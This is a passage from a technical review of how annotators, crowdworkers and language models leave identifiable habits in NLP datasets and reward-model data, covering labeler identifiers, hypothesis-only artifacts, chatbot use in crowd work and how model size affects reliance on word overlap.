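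A model trained on a second new set, with premises from Wikipedia, did no better than guessing on MNLI, but it also failed on held-out examples from its own dataset, so it had probably learned nothing to transfer. These habits may not require human writers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses correctly labeled 82% to 88% of the hypotheses written by GPT-4.

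Patterns from the instructions should usually survive a change of writers as well, but people may not copy them equally. Different people wrote the training and held-out sets of ROPES, the dataset with only 11 writers. Parmar and colleagues found its instruction pattern, "which" followed by a verb such as "is" or "would", in 74.1% of the training questions they counted but only 20.7% of the held-out ones. If all the writers saw the same examples, some imitated them far more than others. A habit that began in the instructions then depends partly on the writer, and a writer-disjoint split can expose some of the model's reliance on it.

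To expose habits that all the writers share, researchers need a test set that people wrote under different conditions. The best system for the story cloze test read the whole story and scored 77.6% on the original test, but only 60.8% on Sharma and colleagues' new version. People scored 100% on both, so the new endings were no more ambiguous than the old ones.

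## Does it matter who gave the labels when the text came from elsewhere?

The people discussed so far wrote the text themselves, so it reflected their habits. In many other datasets, annotators only judge existing tweets, comments or chatbot replies, so the text carries no trace of them. When five people judge the same tweet, its words don't indicate whose label a model has to predict, so the model needs an explicit identifier for each annotator.

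This makes the ID gain easier to interpret. The text normally contains no information about who labeled it, so the gain measures the full value of knowing the labeler, whereas for writers it leaves out whatever the model has already recovered from the text. The exception is when labelers work on different material. If one person judged all the tweets about an election, the model can identify that person from the topic.

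The identifier may also capture legitimate differences between annotators. A label for whether a joke is funny records one person's judgment, and two people can disagree without either being wrong.

### Eight datasets with known labelers

In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined eight such datasets into a benchmark called TID-8. They treated each person's label as a separate example, so the same text can appear with several answers, and the same people labeled both the training and the test examples. The table gives BERT-base's accuracy, averaged over ten runs, on the five datasets with more than six labelers.

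| Dataset | What people judged | Labelers | Labels per person | Text only | Pasted identifier | Labeler vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDomain Agreement | Whether a tweet is offensive | 819 | 60 | 75.1% | 64.8% | 75.7% |
| Go Emotions | Emotion in a comment | 82 | 2,361 | 63.0% | 60.9% | 70.0% |
| Humor | Which of two texts is funnier | 1,059 | 133 | 54.3% | 52.1% | 58.2% |
| CommitmentBank | Entailment, on a seven-point scale | 496 | 24 | 40.8% | 40.8% | 44.2% |
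| Sentiment | Positive or negative, on a five-point scale | 1,481 | 41 | 47.1% | 39.2% | 60.2% |

For the "pasted identifier" column, Deng and colleagues simply joined the labeler's identifier to the text. For the last column, they gave each labeler a vector *a*, a list of numbers that starts out random and that training adjusts along with the rest of the model. The model first averages the vectors of the words into a vector *s* for the whole text. It then computes a weight,

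*α* = (*W<sub>s</sub>s*) · (*W<sub>a</sub>a*),

where *W<sub>s</sub>* and *W<sub>a</sub>* are learned matrices, and adds *αa* to the vector of the marker at the start of the text, from which BERT makes its classification. Because *α* depends on the text, a labeler's vector can matter a lot for one tweet and little for another.

Deng and colleagues also tried a vector that averages the learned vectors of all the labels a person gave to other texts. The average reflects only how often the person used each label, but it produced most of the benefit, raising accuracy to 68.5% on Go Emotions and 62.9% on Sentiment. On Sentiment, always guessing a labeler's most common label was right 49.5% of the time, compared with 47.1% for BERT using only the text. Much of the gain for these labelers therefore comes from label frequency, unlike the ID gain for MNLI's writers.

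Friends QIA, one of the three small datasets, serves as a control because its labelers disagreed on only four of some 5,600 examples. Knowing who labeled an example should therefore not help a model, and adding the labeler vector changed BERT-base's accuracy by only 0.3 points.

### Why did pasting the identifier fail?

Adding annotator IDs to the text lowered accuracy in 28 of the 30 combinations of model and large dataset, whereas Geva and colleagues had raised accuracy with a similar method. The amount of data per person is one possible reason, but it doesn't fit every dataset. MNLI's writers produced over 1,000 examples each on average, compared with 60 labels per person for the offensive tweets. But OpenBookQA had the largest gain with an average of only 65 questions per writer, and Go Emotions lost 2 points despite having thousands of labels per person.

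A useless identifier should leave accuracy roughly unchanged, so a loss of 10 points suggests that the extra text disrupted training. Deng and colleagues' results for unfamiliar labelers support this. With a pasted identifier, BERT scored 67.3% on offensive tweets judged by people absent from the training data and 64.8% on those judged by people it had trained on. On the other four datasets, the two scores were within a point of each other. The model had apparently learned nothing useful about any labeler from the identifiers.

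Their training settings may explain the poor result. They used half of Geva and colleagues' learning rate, and batches of up to 256 examples instead of 10, so the model may have made far fewer adjustments. Other teams have put identifiers into the text successfully. In *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024) added a new token for each labeler, with its own learned vector, and F1 on the same collection of offensive tweets rose from 73.0 to 77.7. *Beyond Demographics* added plain numbers to the text, tuned the learning rate for each setting, and found large gains for known labelers on five datasets, including the Sentiment data, where Deng and colleagues' identifiers had lowered performance by 8 points. It used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, so the model's size may also have helped.

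A model with more parameters for each labeler does not necessarily perform better. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, compared learning a vector for each labeler with training a separate output layer for each. On the offensive tweets, the vectors reached an F1 of 69.7, the separate layers 61.9, and a model that ignored who the labelers were 66.8. People who label few texts provide too little data to train their own layer well.

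### Does the gain change with model size?

Deng and colleagues tested the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa (a later model of the same type) on TID-8. Their results are a rare measurement of the ID gain at different model sizes. The table shows the average gain from the labeler vector, calculated from the accuracies they reported.

| Model | Base, five datasets | Large, five datasets | Base, without Sentiment | Large, without Sentiment |
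|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 5.6 points | 4.5 points | 3.7 points | 3.4 points |
| RoBERTa | 1.5 points | −0.4 points | 2.1 points | −0.1 points |
| DeBERTa | 3.7 points | 5.9 points | 3.0 points | 2.5 points |

The large version gained more in 7 of the 15 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Individual results varied widely. On Sentiment, the vector raised large DeBERTa's score by 19.6 points and lowered large RoBERTa's by 1.4. Every model used the same learning rate, so some of these differences may reflect how well that rate suited each model.

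Without identifiers, the large models were hardly more accurate than the base ones on these five datasets. Deng and colleagues suggest that large models overfit when labelers disagree. A simpler explanation is that disagreement limits how accurately any model can predict labels from the text. Five people judged each offensive tweet and were unanimous on about 46% of them. On the rest they split four to one or three to two, so the best possible guess is right 80% or 60% of the time. The maximum accuracy without identifiers is therefore between 78% and 89%, and all six models scored 75% or 76%. On Friends QIA, where people agreed, every large model beat its base version.

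### Labelers the model has not seen

Deng and colleagues also trained BERT-base on 70% of the labelers and tested it on the other 30%.

| Dataset | Text only, known labelers | Text only, new labelers | Labeler vector, known labelers | Labeler vector, new labelers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDomain Agreement | 75.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 73.9% |
| Go Emotions | 63.0% | 62.9% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Humor | 54.3% | 54.3% | 58.2% | 53.5% |
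| CommitmentBank | 40.8% | 40.8% | 44.2% | 40.3% |
| Sentiment | 47.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% | 40.8% |

The text-only model lost almost nothing on four of the datasets, as expected, since it could not distinguish between labelers. The exception was Sentiment, where it lost 3 points.

Deng and colleagues' vector model scored 8 points lower on Go Emotions and 19 lower on Sentiment for new labelers than for known ones. They describe the loss as minimal except on Sentiment, which is true in comparison with the text-only model. The vector model's advantage disappeared on every dataset because it had no trained vectors for new people. *Beyond Demographics* found the same with Llama 3, and a labeler's age, gender, race and education did not help with new people either. Those attributes had helped with known labelers, but mainly with people whose combination of attributes was unique and therefore identified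 them.

### Preferences for chatbot replies

Developers of chat models depend heavily on labelers. A labeler typically compares two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. From these choices, developers train a reward model, which gives each reply a score *r* such that

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*<sub>B</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>)),

and then they train the chat model to produce replies with high scores. The usual reward model has no information about who made each choice.

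*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) tested how well reward models predict the choices of new labelers. It divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of held-out labelers' choices and 72.4% of the choices of labelers in the training data. Since each group was held out in turn, differences in difficulty between groups should largely cancel out.

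A reward model learns the average preferences of the people who labeled its training data, and another group's average will differ a little. That difference could explain the 2.8-point drop even if the model can't recognize individual labelers. Recognition may have contributed slightly, because labelers had written some of the prompts themselves.

*LoRe* (2025) repeated this kind of test on two public datasets. In one, paid workers chose between summaries of Reddit posts. In the other, PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated their own conversations with chatbots.

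| Dataset | Model | Known people | New people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Starting model | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| Reddit summaries | Ordinary reward model | 63.2% | 64.3% |
| PRISM | Starting model | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| PRISM | Ordinary reward model | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| PRISM | PAL (personalized) | 70.8% | 59.0% |
| PRISM | LoRe (personalized) | 71.0% | 71.0% |

The ordinary reward model did no worse on new Reddit workers but scored 3 points lower on new PRISM users. Half of that gap existed before the model was trained on PRISM, so familiarity with the users seen in training could explain only the remaining 1.5 points or so.

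PAL, an earlier method that learns each person's tastes, did much better than the ordinary model on known people but worse on new ones. The labeler vectors showed the same pattern on Sentiment. LoRe avoided this problem by learning a few basic scoring functions from everyone and estimating only how to mix them for each new person. It used about four of that person's choices to do this, so its new people were not completely unknown to it.

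A more recent result has no comparison with known people. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained a reward model on 1,113 PRISM users and correctly predicted 64.0% of the choices of 278 others. Raj then modeled how each person used PRISM's 100-point rating scale,

rating = *α* × *r* + *β*,

with a separate slope *α* and offset *β* for each person. This lowered the typical error in predicting ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points. It could not change which of two replies came out ahead, because a positive slope and a constant offset preserve the order, and accuracy on pairs was 68.3% either way. Part of what makes labelers look different is therefore just how generously they grade.

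How well a reward model serves strangers depends on how many people it learned from. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derived a limit on how far a model's error on its training data can be from its error on the whole population. With *m* labelers who judge *n* pairs each, and *m* large, the limit for a given model is approximately

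√(2*g*(*W*/*n* + *B*) / *m*).

*W* is how much the error varies within one person's judgments, *B* is how much the average error varies between people, and *g* depends on how certain the guarantee has to be. More judgments from the same people reduce only *W*/*n*. For a fixed budget, the limit is lowest with one judgment each from as many people as possible. Learning the tastes of particular people instead requires many judgments from each of fewer people. Sarumi and colleagues found that the benefit of identifiers depended most on the number of labels per person, and on most datasets it leveled off after a couple of hundred.

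### A contaminant or a perspective?

Geva and colleagues regard the annotator's influence as a contaminant, which is hard to dispute when annotators write the text. Some developers of reward models take a similar view of disagreement between labelers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn spurious cues, such as the format of the text. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), three people judged each pair of replies. Training barely improved a reward model's score when it was tested on one person's choice per pair, but raised it by 4 points when the test used only choices on which labelers agreed. The paper concludes that single judgments are too noisy. Real differences in taste would produce the same result, though, because a model can't predict either one without knowing which labeler made each choice.

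The opposing view is that disagreement is information. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on annotation, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue that merging labels into a single "ground truth" erases legitimate differences, especially those of people outside the majority. Barreto and colleagues give an example. If 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% the other, a system that gives the majority's choice disappoints the same 49% every time.

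Which view is right depends partly on what labelers are asked and partly on what the model is for. The right answer depends on the labeler when the question is whether a reply is funny, but not when it is whether the reply contains a factual error. Sarumi and colleagues tested labeler tokens on tweets about Brexit that six people had judged for hate speech. The tokens raised F1 from 68.6 to 77.6 for individual labels but lowered it from 72.7 to 72.2 for the majority label.

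Better predictions from adding annotator IDs cannot settle the matter, because an ID captures any consistent labeling habit. Someone who clicks "neutral" on everything to finish quickly is extremely predictable once a model has their ID. The Sentiment team checked for such repetition and for suspiciously fast work, but a labeler who consistently misreads the instructions could pass both checks.

Asking people the same question twice at least separates steady tendencies from passing ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot replies after three days, and they preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time. If people agree with themselves at a rate *c*, and ties are ignored, even a perfect model of each person can predict at most (1 + √(2*c* − 1)) / 2 of their choices, which here is 80%. The limit would be as low as 68% if people were certain about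 some pairs and chose at random on the rest. With only 75 comparisons these figures are rough, but they suggest that a good part of the disagreement between labelers comes from people changing their minds rather than from perspective or bias.

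## What happens when a language model writes the examples?

A dataset builder can use a language model instead of crowdworkers to write every example. The most productive crowdworker wrote 10% of the examples in MNLI and, in OpenBookQA, 24%. If GPT-4 writes a whole dataset, it is the only writer, so a writer-disjoint split is impossible.

Treating a model as one writer makes sense only if its texts resemble one another. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) had 12 models answer about 5,000 prompts 50 times each. Answers by the same model to the same prompt were more alike than essays by people on a shared prompt. GPT-4's answers varied the most, and those of WizardLM-2, a Microsoft model, varied the least. The result shows that a dataset builder loses variety by replacing a crowd with a model. It doesn't show that one model's texts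 are more alike than one person's would be, because the essays presumably came from many people.

### Crowdworkers who use chatbots

Workers can also paste in a chatbot's answers, so a model may write part of a dataset without the builder knowing. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid MTurk workers to summarize medical abstracts. To detect chatbot use, they trained a classifier on summaries people wrote before ChatGPT was released and on summaries ChatGPT wrote. They also logged keystrokes, which showed that workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything. The classifier labeled all five as human. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task a month later on Prolific, a marketplace aimed at researchers.

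Later studies relied more on participants' behavior to detect AI use. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) looked for answers that participants had pasted, or that were too long for the number of keys they had pressed. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave people a short survey about drones and flagged those who admitted using AI, who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open question.

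Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report the newest figure in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched the two by time. They then used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer.

| Study | Data from | Platform | Sample | Estimated chatbot use |
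|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | June 2023 | MTurk | 46 summaries | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | July 2023 | Prolific | 168 summaries | 33–35% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | May–July 2025 | Prolific | 928 people | about 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Prolific | 50 people | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | MTurk | 49 people | 84% |
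| Sehgal and colleagues | December 2022–February 2026 | Prolific | 712,930 submissions | 1% |

Sehgal and colleagues found no trend over more than three years, although the Prolific figures seem to show a steep decline. Differences between the tasks explain more of the gap. Summarizing an abstract is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, whereas the 1% covers every kind of study the participants took part in. The 1% also excludes other chatbots, which three quarters of the participants used at least monthly. None of the studies measured chatbot use in a task like writing NLI hypotheses or exam questions. The rate for such tasks is probably above 1%, since a chatbot can easily do the whole task.

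MTurk, where workers wrote SNLI, now looks unusable for this purpose. About 41% of Xu and Malkin's MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested for AI agents that complete surveys on their own. On MTurk, 41% of respondents failed at least one test, compared with 6% on Prolific and 2.4% of people tested in person. The older datasets avoided these problems because people wrote them years before ChatGPT.

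Other figures come from surveys asking people whether they have ever used a chatbot. Nearly a third of some 800 Prolific users said they had, according to Stanford's Graduate School of Business. In Sehgal and colleagues' survey, 11% said so, although the donated histories showed that 68% of the 408 participants had done so at least once. Most did so rarely, and 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The effect on a dataset therefore depends heavily on whether its main writers include a frequent user.

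Hidden chatbot use also undermines writer-disjoint splits. Suppose two workers both paste in ChatGPT's answers, and the builder puts one worker's examples in the training set and the other's in the test set. The workers' identifiers differ, but ChatGPT wrote both sets of examples. A model that has learned ChatGPT's habits keeps its advantage on the test set, so the split doesn't reveal that the model relies on writing style.

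### Giving models the SNLI instructions

Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and PaLM 2 the instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received, with small changes to make the output machine-readable. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. When the researchers checked 300 pairs from each source, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. They dropped PaLM 2, having agreed with only 77% of its labels.

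They then trained two kinds of hypothesis-only classifier. One was BERT. The other was Naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate evidence and picks the label *l* with the highest score:

score(*l*) = log *P*(*l*) + Σ<sub>w</sub> log *P*(*w* | *l*)

The classifiers trained on human hypotheses did better on GPT-4's text (82% for Naive Bayes and 88% for BERT) than on new human text (64% and 72%). This is surprising because classifiers usually do best on the kind of text they trained on. The counts of giveaway words help explain it. The two training samples are the same size.

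| Word | Label it indicates | Human: uses | Human: share with that label | GPT-4: uses | GPT-4: share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| interacting | Entailment | 34 | 85% | 1,377 | 98% |
| activity | Entailment | 47 | 83% | 1,250 | 97% |
| sleeping | Contradiction | 1,747 | 84% | 2,326 | 91% |

GPT-4 used some of the same words that give away the label in crowdworkers' examples, but it used them more often and more consistently with the same label. For example, a classifier trained on human-written text can learn that "interacting" suggests entailment, but the word rarely appears there. It appears 40 times as often in GPT-4's text, and the classifier is almost always right to predict entailment from it.

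GPT-4 also repeated itself, using the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions. Bowman and colleagues had warned SNLI's workers against reusing stock sentences. With only the ten most informative words, Naive Bayes scored above 60% on every model-written dataset, whereas ten words were almost useless on SNLI.

Some words that reveal the label came from the instructions, which used "The pets are sitting on a couch" as an example of a false caption. Mistral used "sitting" 14,564 times and "couch" 2,330 times, mostly in contradictions. "Couch" also indicates contradiction in the human data, where it appears 477 times, so some workers may have copied it too.

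### How well do artifacts transfer between models?

An earlier version of the paper, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gives BERT's accuracy for every pairing of training-set writer and test-set writer.

| Trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (people) | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
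| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Guessing would score about 33%, so every classifier learned something that worked on every other writer. But in each column, where the test hypotheses stay the same, the classifier trained on that column's writer did best. Training on a different writer lowered the score by 7 to 24 points, and by 16 on average. When Vania and colleagues repeated MNLI's procedure with a new crowd, the corresponding loss was only 1.3 points. Their training sets were much smaller, so their classifiers may have learned only the most common cues, but the contrast suggests that two models differ more in their artifacts than two crowds do.

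Proebsting and Poliak observe that classifiers trained on one model's text did much better on other models' text than on SNLI, and suggest that the models may share similar biases. However, SNLI's labels are harder to predict from the hypothesis alone. Even the classifier trained on SNLI scored only 72% on it, while the other three scored at least 86% on their own writer's text. A fairer comparison removes the difficulty of each test set. If *a*(X, Y) is the accuracy of a classifier trained on writer X and tested on writer Y, the average loss from switching writers is

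½ [(*a*(X, X) − *a*(Y, X)) + (*a*(Y, Y) − *a*(X, Y))].

Each pair of parentheses compares two classifiers on the same test set. Averaging the two directions also cancels any general advantage of one training set over the other. By this measure, the loss is 7.5 points between GPT-4 and the SNLI crowdworkers, 15 between Llama 2 and Mistral, 16.5 between GPT-4 and Llama 2, and 21 between GPT-4 and Mistral. GPT-4's artifacts were therefore closer to the crowdworkers' than to either other model's.

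One possible reason is that GPT-4's training data included SNLI. GPT-4 could have learned the crowdworkers' general approach, though it didn't simply copy their hypotheses, since its words for a given premise and label overlapped little with theirs. Proebsting and Poliak wanted to check this with models whose training data is public, but those models couldn't write accurate entailments.

### Recognizing which model wrote a text

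Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek the same prompts. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each of the five chatbots to identify which one wrote a reply. It was right for 97.1% of new replies, compared with 20% for guessing. This is cleaner evidence of style than Geva and colleagues had for human writers, because with shared prompts the subject of a reply couldn't reveal its source.

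To find out what the classifier was using, the team altered the texts and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original replies | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| The same, with words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same, with letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% |
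| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Shuffling the words destroys grammar and sentence structure but leaves the word counts intact, and those were enough for 88.9% accuracy. Even very common words help. Claude, for example, used "the", "and" and "of" much less than the other models. Translation removes every English word but keeps the reply's content and, largely, its order. A summary also loses most of the detail, but accuracy was still almost three times chance.

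Classifiers reached around 90% accuracy using either meaning or exact word choice alone, so the results don't support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that meaning plays a larger role. A classifier trained on reworded text can still identify which model wrote the original. Changing the sampling settings, which control how randomly a model chooses words, also doesn't make its text look like the work of a different model. A classifier could barely tell apart texts that one model generated with different settings.

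These replies were much longer than the sentences in an NLI dataset. Limiting four smaller models to 100 words lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%, but SNLI hypotheses average eight or nine words. The classifier identified the model behind about half of the chatbots' replies from the first word or word fragment alone, but this was partly because ChatGPT often opens with "Certainly!", which would never begin a hypothesis. It is unknown how well a classifier could identify the model behind a single hypothesis.

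The same study tested whether models pick up the style of the text they train on. A classifier could tell base versions of Llama and Gemma apart 96.5% of the time. After Sun and colleagues fine-tuned both on dialogues that ChatGPT had written, accuracy fell to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The team also fine-tuned two copies of a third model, Qwen, one on Llama's replies and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time. A model's style therefore depends heavily on who wrote its training text.

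### Is a model's style stable?

Calling a model a writer with a style assumes that the style persists across subjects and releases. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both assumptions on texts by five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. They trained classifiers on four kinds of text, including news and product reviews, written by the oldest of four versions in each family. They then tested the classifiers on text from the three later versions, on patents and Stack Exchange answers, and on both changes together. For the new kinds of text, they also told the models to write as a particular persona.

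| Method | Familiar topics and versions | New topics | New versions | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues' method | 99.6% | 95.0% | 72.0% | 65.3% |
| Ko and colleagues' method | 99.7% | 98.0% | 84.3% | 74.3% |

Sun and colleagues' method was the best of the nine earlier ones when both changed. Ko and colleagues adapted a language model to predict text by each family, instead of training a classifier to name the family. This gives a probability for each word (or piece of a word) based on those before it. At every word, their method scores each family by comparing its probability with the other families'. It caps each score to keep a few unusual words from determining the result, then averages the scores over the text.

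Changing the GPT version made a large difference, much more than changing the topic, which had little effect. The versions are therefore more like a series of related writers than a single writer. Using one version to write the training set and a later one to write the test set partly separates the writers. If a model has learned the habits of an old version, its advantage may shrink when a newer version writes the next test.

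The drop to 65% overstates how much the style changed, because Ko and colleagues found more of it in the same texts. Even 74% is a lower bound on how much of the style persists, since a better method might find more.

Models from different families may also have similar styles. Ko and colleagues took six models that others had trained on the output of GPT, Claude or Gemini, and used their method to identify which of the three each text most resembled. For each of the six models, the method picked the right family for most texts. It also assigned 91% of the texts by DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT and 85% of those by Kimi-K2.6 to Claude. Because the method could choose only among three families, this doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on GPT's output or Kimi on Claude's. But a builder who trains on examples by GPT and tests on examples by DeepSeek can't assume that the two have independent styles.

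### Does a model use the style to answer?

As with human writers, being able to recognize GPT-4's NLI examples doesn't prove that a model trained on them uses the cues that identify GPT-4. Sun and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on another model's replies transfers style, but their model was trained to reproduce the text. That is different from using ChatGPT's habits to choose between entailment and contradiction.

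Showing that a model relies on the style of the language model that wrote its training examples requires testing it on examples written by a different one. Such tests exist for AI-text detectors. *LLMTrace* (2025) removed whole model families from a detector's training data, and its F1 on the missing families fell by less than 1.5 points. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) found that detectors trained on text by Qwen or Solar did poorly on text by Llama. The first detector may have done better because it still had many other families to learn from. But a detector's task is to recognize machine-written text, so neither result shows whether style affects a model's answers on other tasks.

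*Silencer* (2025) found that models score too high on mathematics and language-understanding benchmarks they generated. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) examines the same bias by comparing how a model ranks on its own test set with how it ranks on other models' sets. It matters which model writes the benchmark, but the model's style is only one possible reason. A model may also leave out questions it can't answer, and when it writes the answer key too, its mistakes count as correct.

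No study seems to have trained a model on both premises and hypotheses from some generators, tested it on another generator's examples, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. The closest evidence is the hypothesis-only results, which show that part of what a classifier learns from one model's examples fails on another's. But those classifiers had only artifacts to learn from. The missing experiment would be easier to interpret than the tests with human writers, because every generator can write a hypothesis for every premise. The builder could give all the generators the same premises, so that differences in subject matter would not be mistaken for differences in style, and still keep the training and test premises separate.

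## Do larger models pick up a writer's style more readily than giveaway words?

Geva and colleagues ran every experiment on BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest open models now have thousands of times as many, so we can't tell from the 2019 results whether annotator bias has grown or shrunk since.

A larger model understands more of the task and needs cues less, but it can also detect fainter patterns. Even a classifier that only counts words can easily use a giveaway word such as "nobody", while a person's style is spread over many small choices. As models grow, they might shift from relying on giveaway words to relying on style.

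No study seems to have varied model size while measuring how much models rely on individual crowdworkers' writing habits. The available evidence concerns other cues, artificial styles, or only how well models recognize writers. A larger model could recognize writers better without relying more on their habits, so the two need separate measurements.

### Word overlap and model size

*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) provides the clearest result on a lexical cue, in this case word overlap. Word overlap is the number of distinct words two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words in the shorter one. A model that relies on this cue will label an NLI pair as entailment whenever the overlap is high.

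Bandel and colleagues trained models on MNLI and tested them on part of HANS, a set of pairs with high overlap. In half of the pairs, overlap gives the right answer. For example, "The banker near the judge saw the actor" entails "The banker saw the actor". In the other half it gives the wrong one, since "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". Their score, HEUR, is the difference in accuracy between the two halves:

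HEUR = accuracy where overlap is right − accuracy where overlap is wrong

A model that uses only overlap scores 100, and one that ignores it should score about 0. The table gives the medians of six training runs after one and six passes through the training data.

| Model | Passes | Size | MNLI accuracy | Overlap right | Overlap wrong | HEUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 | Base | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 |
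| BERT | 1 | Large | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 63.5 |
| BERT | 6 | Base | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 |
| BERT | 6 | Large | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa | 1 | Base | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa | 1 | Large | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa | 6 | Base | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa | 6 | Large | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 4.2 |

After one pass through the training data, the large models relied on overlap much less than the base models, although their MNLI accuracy was only one or two points higher. Longer training had a similar effect.

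A model can have a low HEUR without having learned the task. After six passes, BERT-base had stopped relying on overlap, with a HEUR of only 18.5, but its accuracy over both halves was about 53%, barely above chance. BERT-large reached 75% accuracy and RoBERTa-large 96%.

Model size helped less with identifying paraphrases, where the models had to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The test set, PAWS, included pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

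| Model | Passes | HEUR, base | HEUR, large | Overlap wrong, base | Overlap wrong, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1 | 84.4 | 76.0 | 9.3% | 19.0% |
| RoBERTa | 6 | 68.2 | 70.9 | 21.9% | 23.9% |
| ELECTRA | 1 | 71.8 | 74.5 | 17.5% | 23.9% |
| ELECTRA | 6 | 54.4 | 51.7 | 35.1% | 42.0% |

HEUR fell with model size in two comparisons and rose in the other two, which doesn't fit the claim that larger models perform consistently better across tasks. The large models got more of the misleading pairs right in all four comparisons, but they also improved on the other pairs, so the gap remained. Even the best model got most of the misleading pairs wrong. On a third task, deciding whether a passage answers a question, the large version of ELECTRA had about half the HEUR of the base version (18.1 against 37.1 after one pass), though the test had only 365 questions.

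### Learning from rare counterexamples

Fewer than 0.1% of MNLI's training pairs, or about 400 at most, contradict the overlap rule. Bandel and colleagues think that larger models learn more from such rare cases, and that the models acquire this ability in pretraining.

To test this, they ranked 3,000 new sentences by how probable a group of language models found them, and measured each model's perplexity on the two ends of the ranking. Perplexity is

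exp(−(1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> log *p*(*w<sub>i</sub>*)),

where *p*(*w<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability that the model gives to the *i*-th of *n* words. It is roughly the number of equally likely words that the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On probable sentences, the large models were only slightly better than the base ones (2.4 against 2.5 for BERT, and 2.2 against 2.4 for RoBERTa). On improbable sentences they were much better, at 9.5 against 11.2 for BERT and 9.4 against 14.1 for RoBERTa.

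This is only weak support for the explanation. Perplexity can't go below 1, so there was far less room to improve on the probable sentences. The experiment also doesn't show that skill with improbable sentences helped the models on HANS.

The evidence that counterexamples matter in general is better. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied accidental patterns in the data that developers use to turn a pretrained model into a chatbot. About 250 of the roughly 940,000 examples in the data for Tülu 3, an open model, teach it to reject questions with false premises, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The finished model also rejected true premises, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues trained models with extra questions about real inventions, these false denials became less common.

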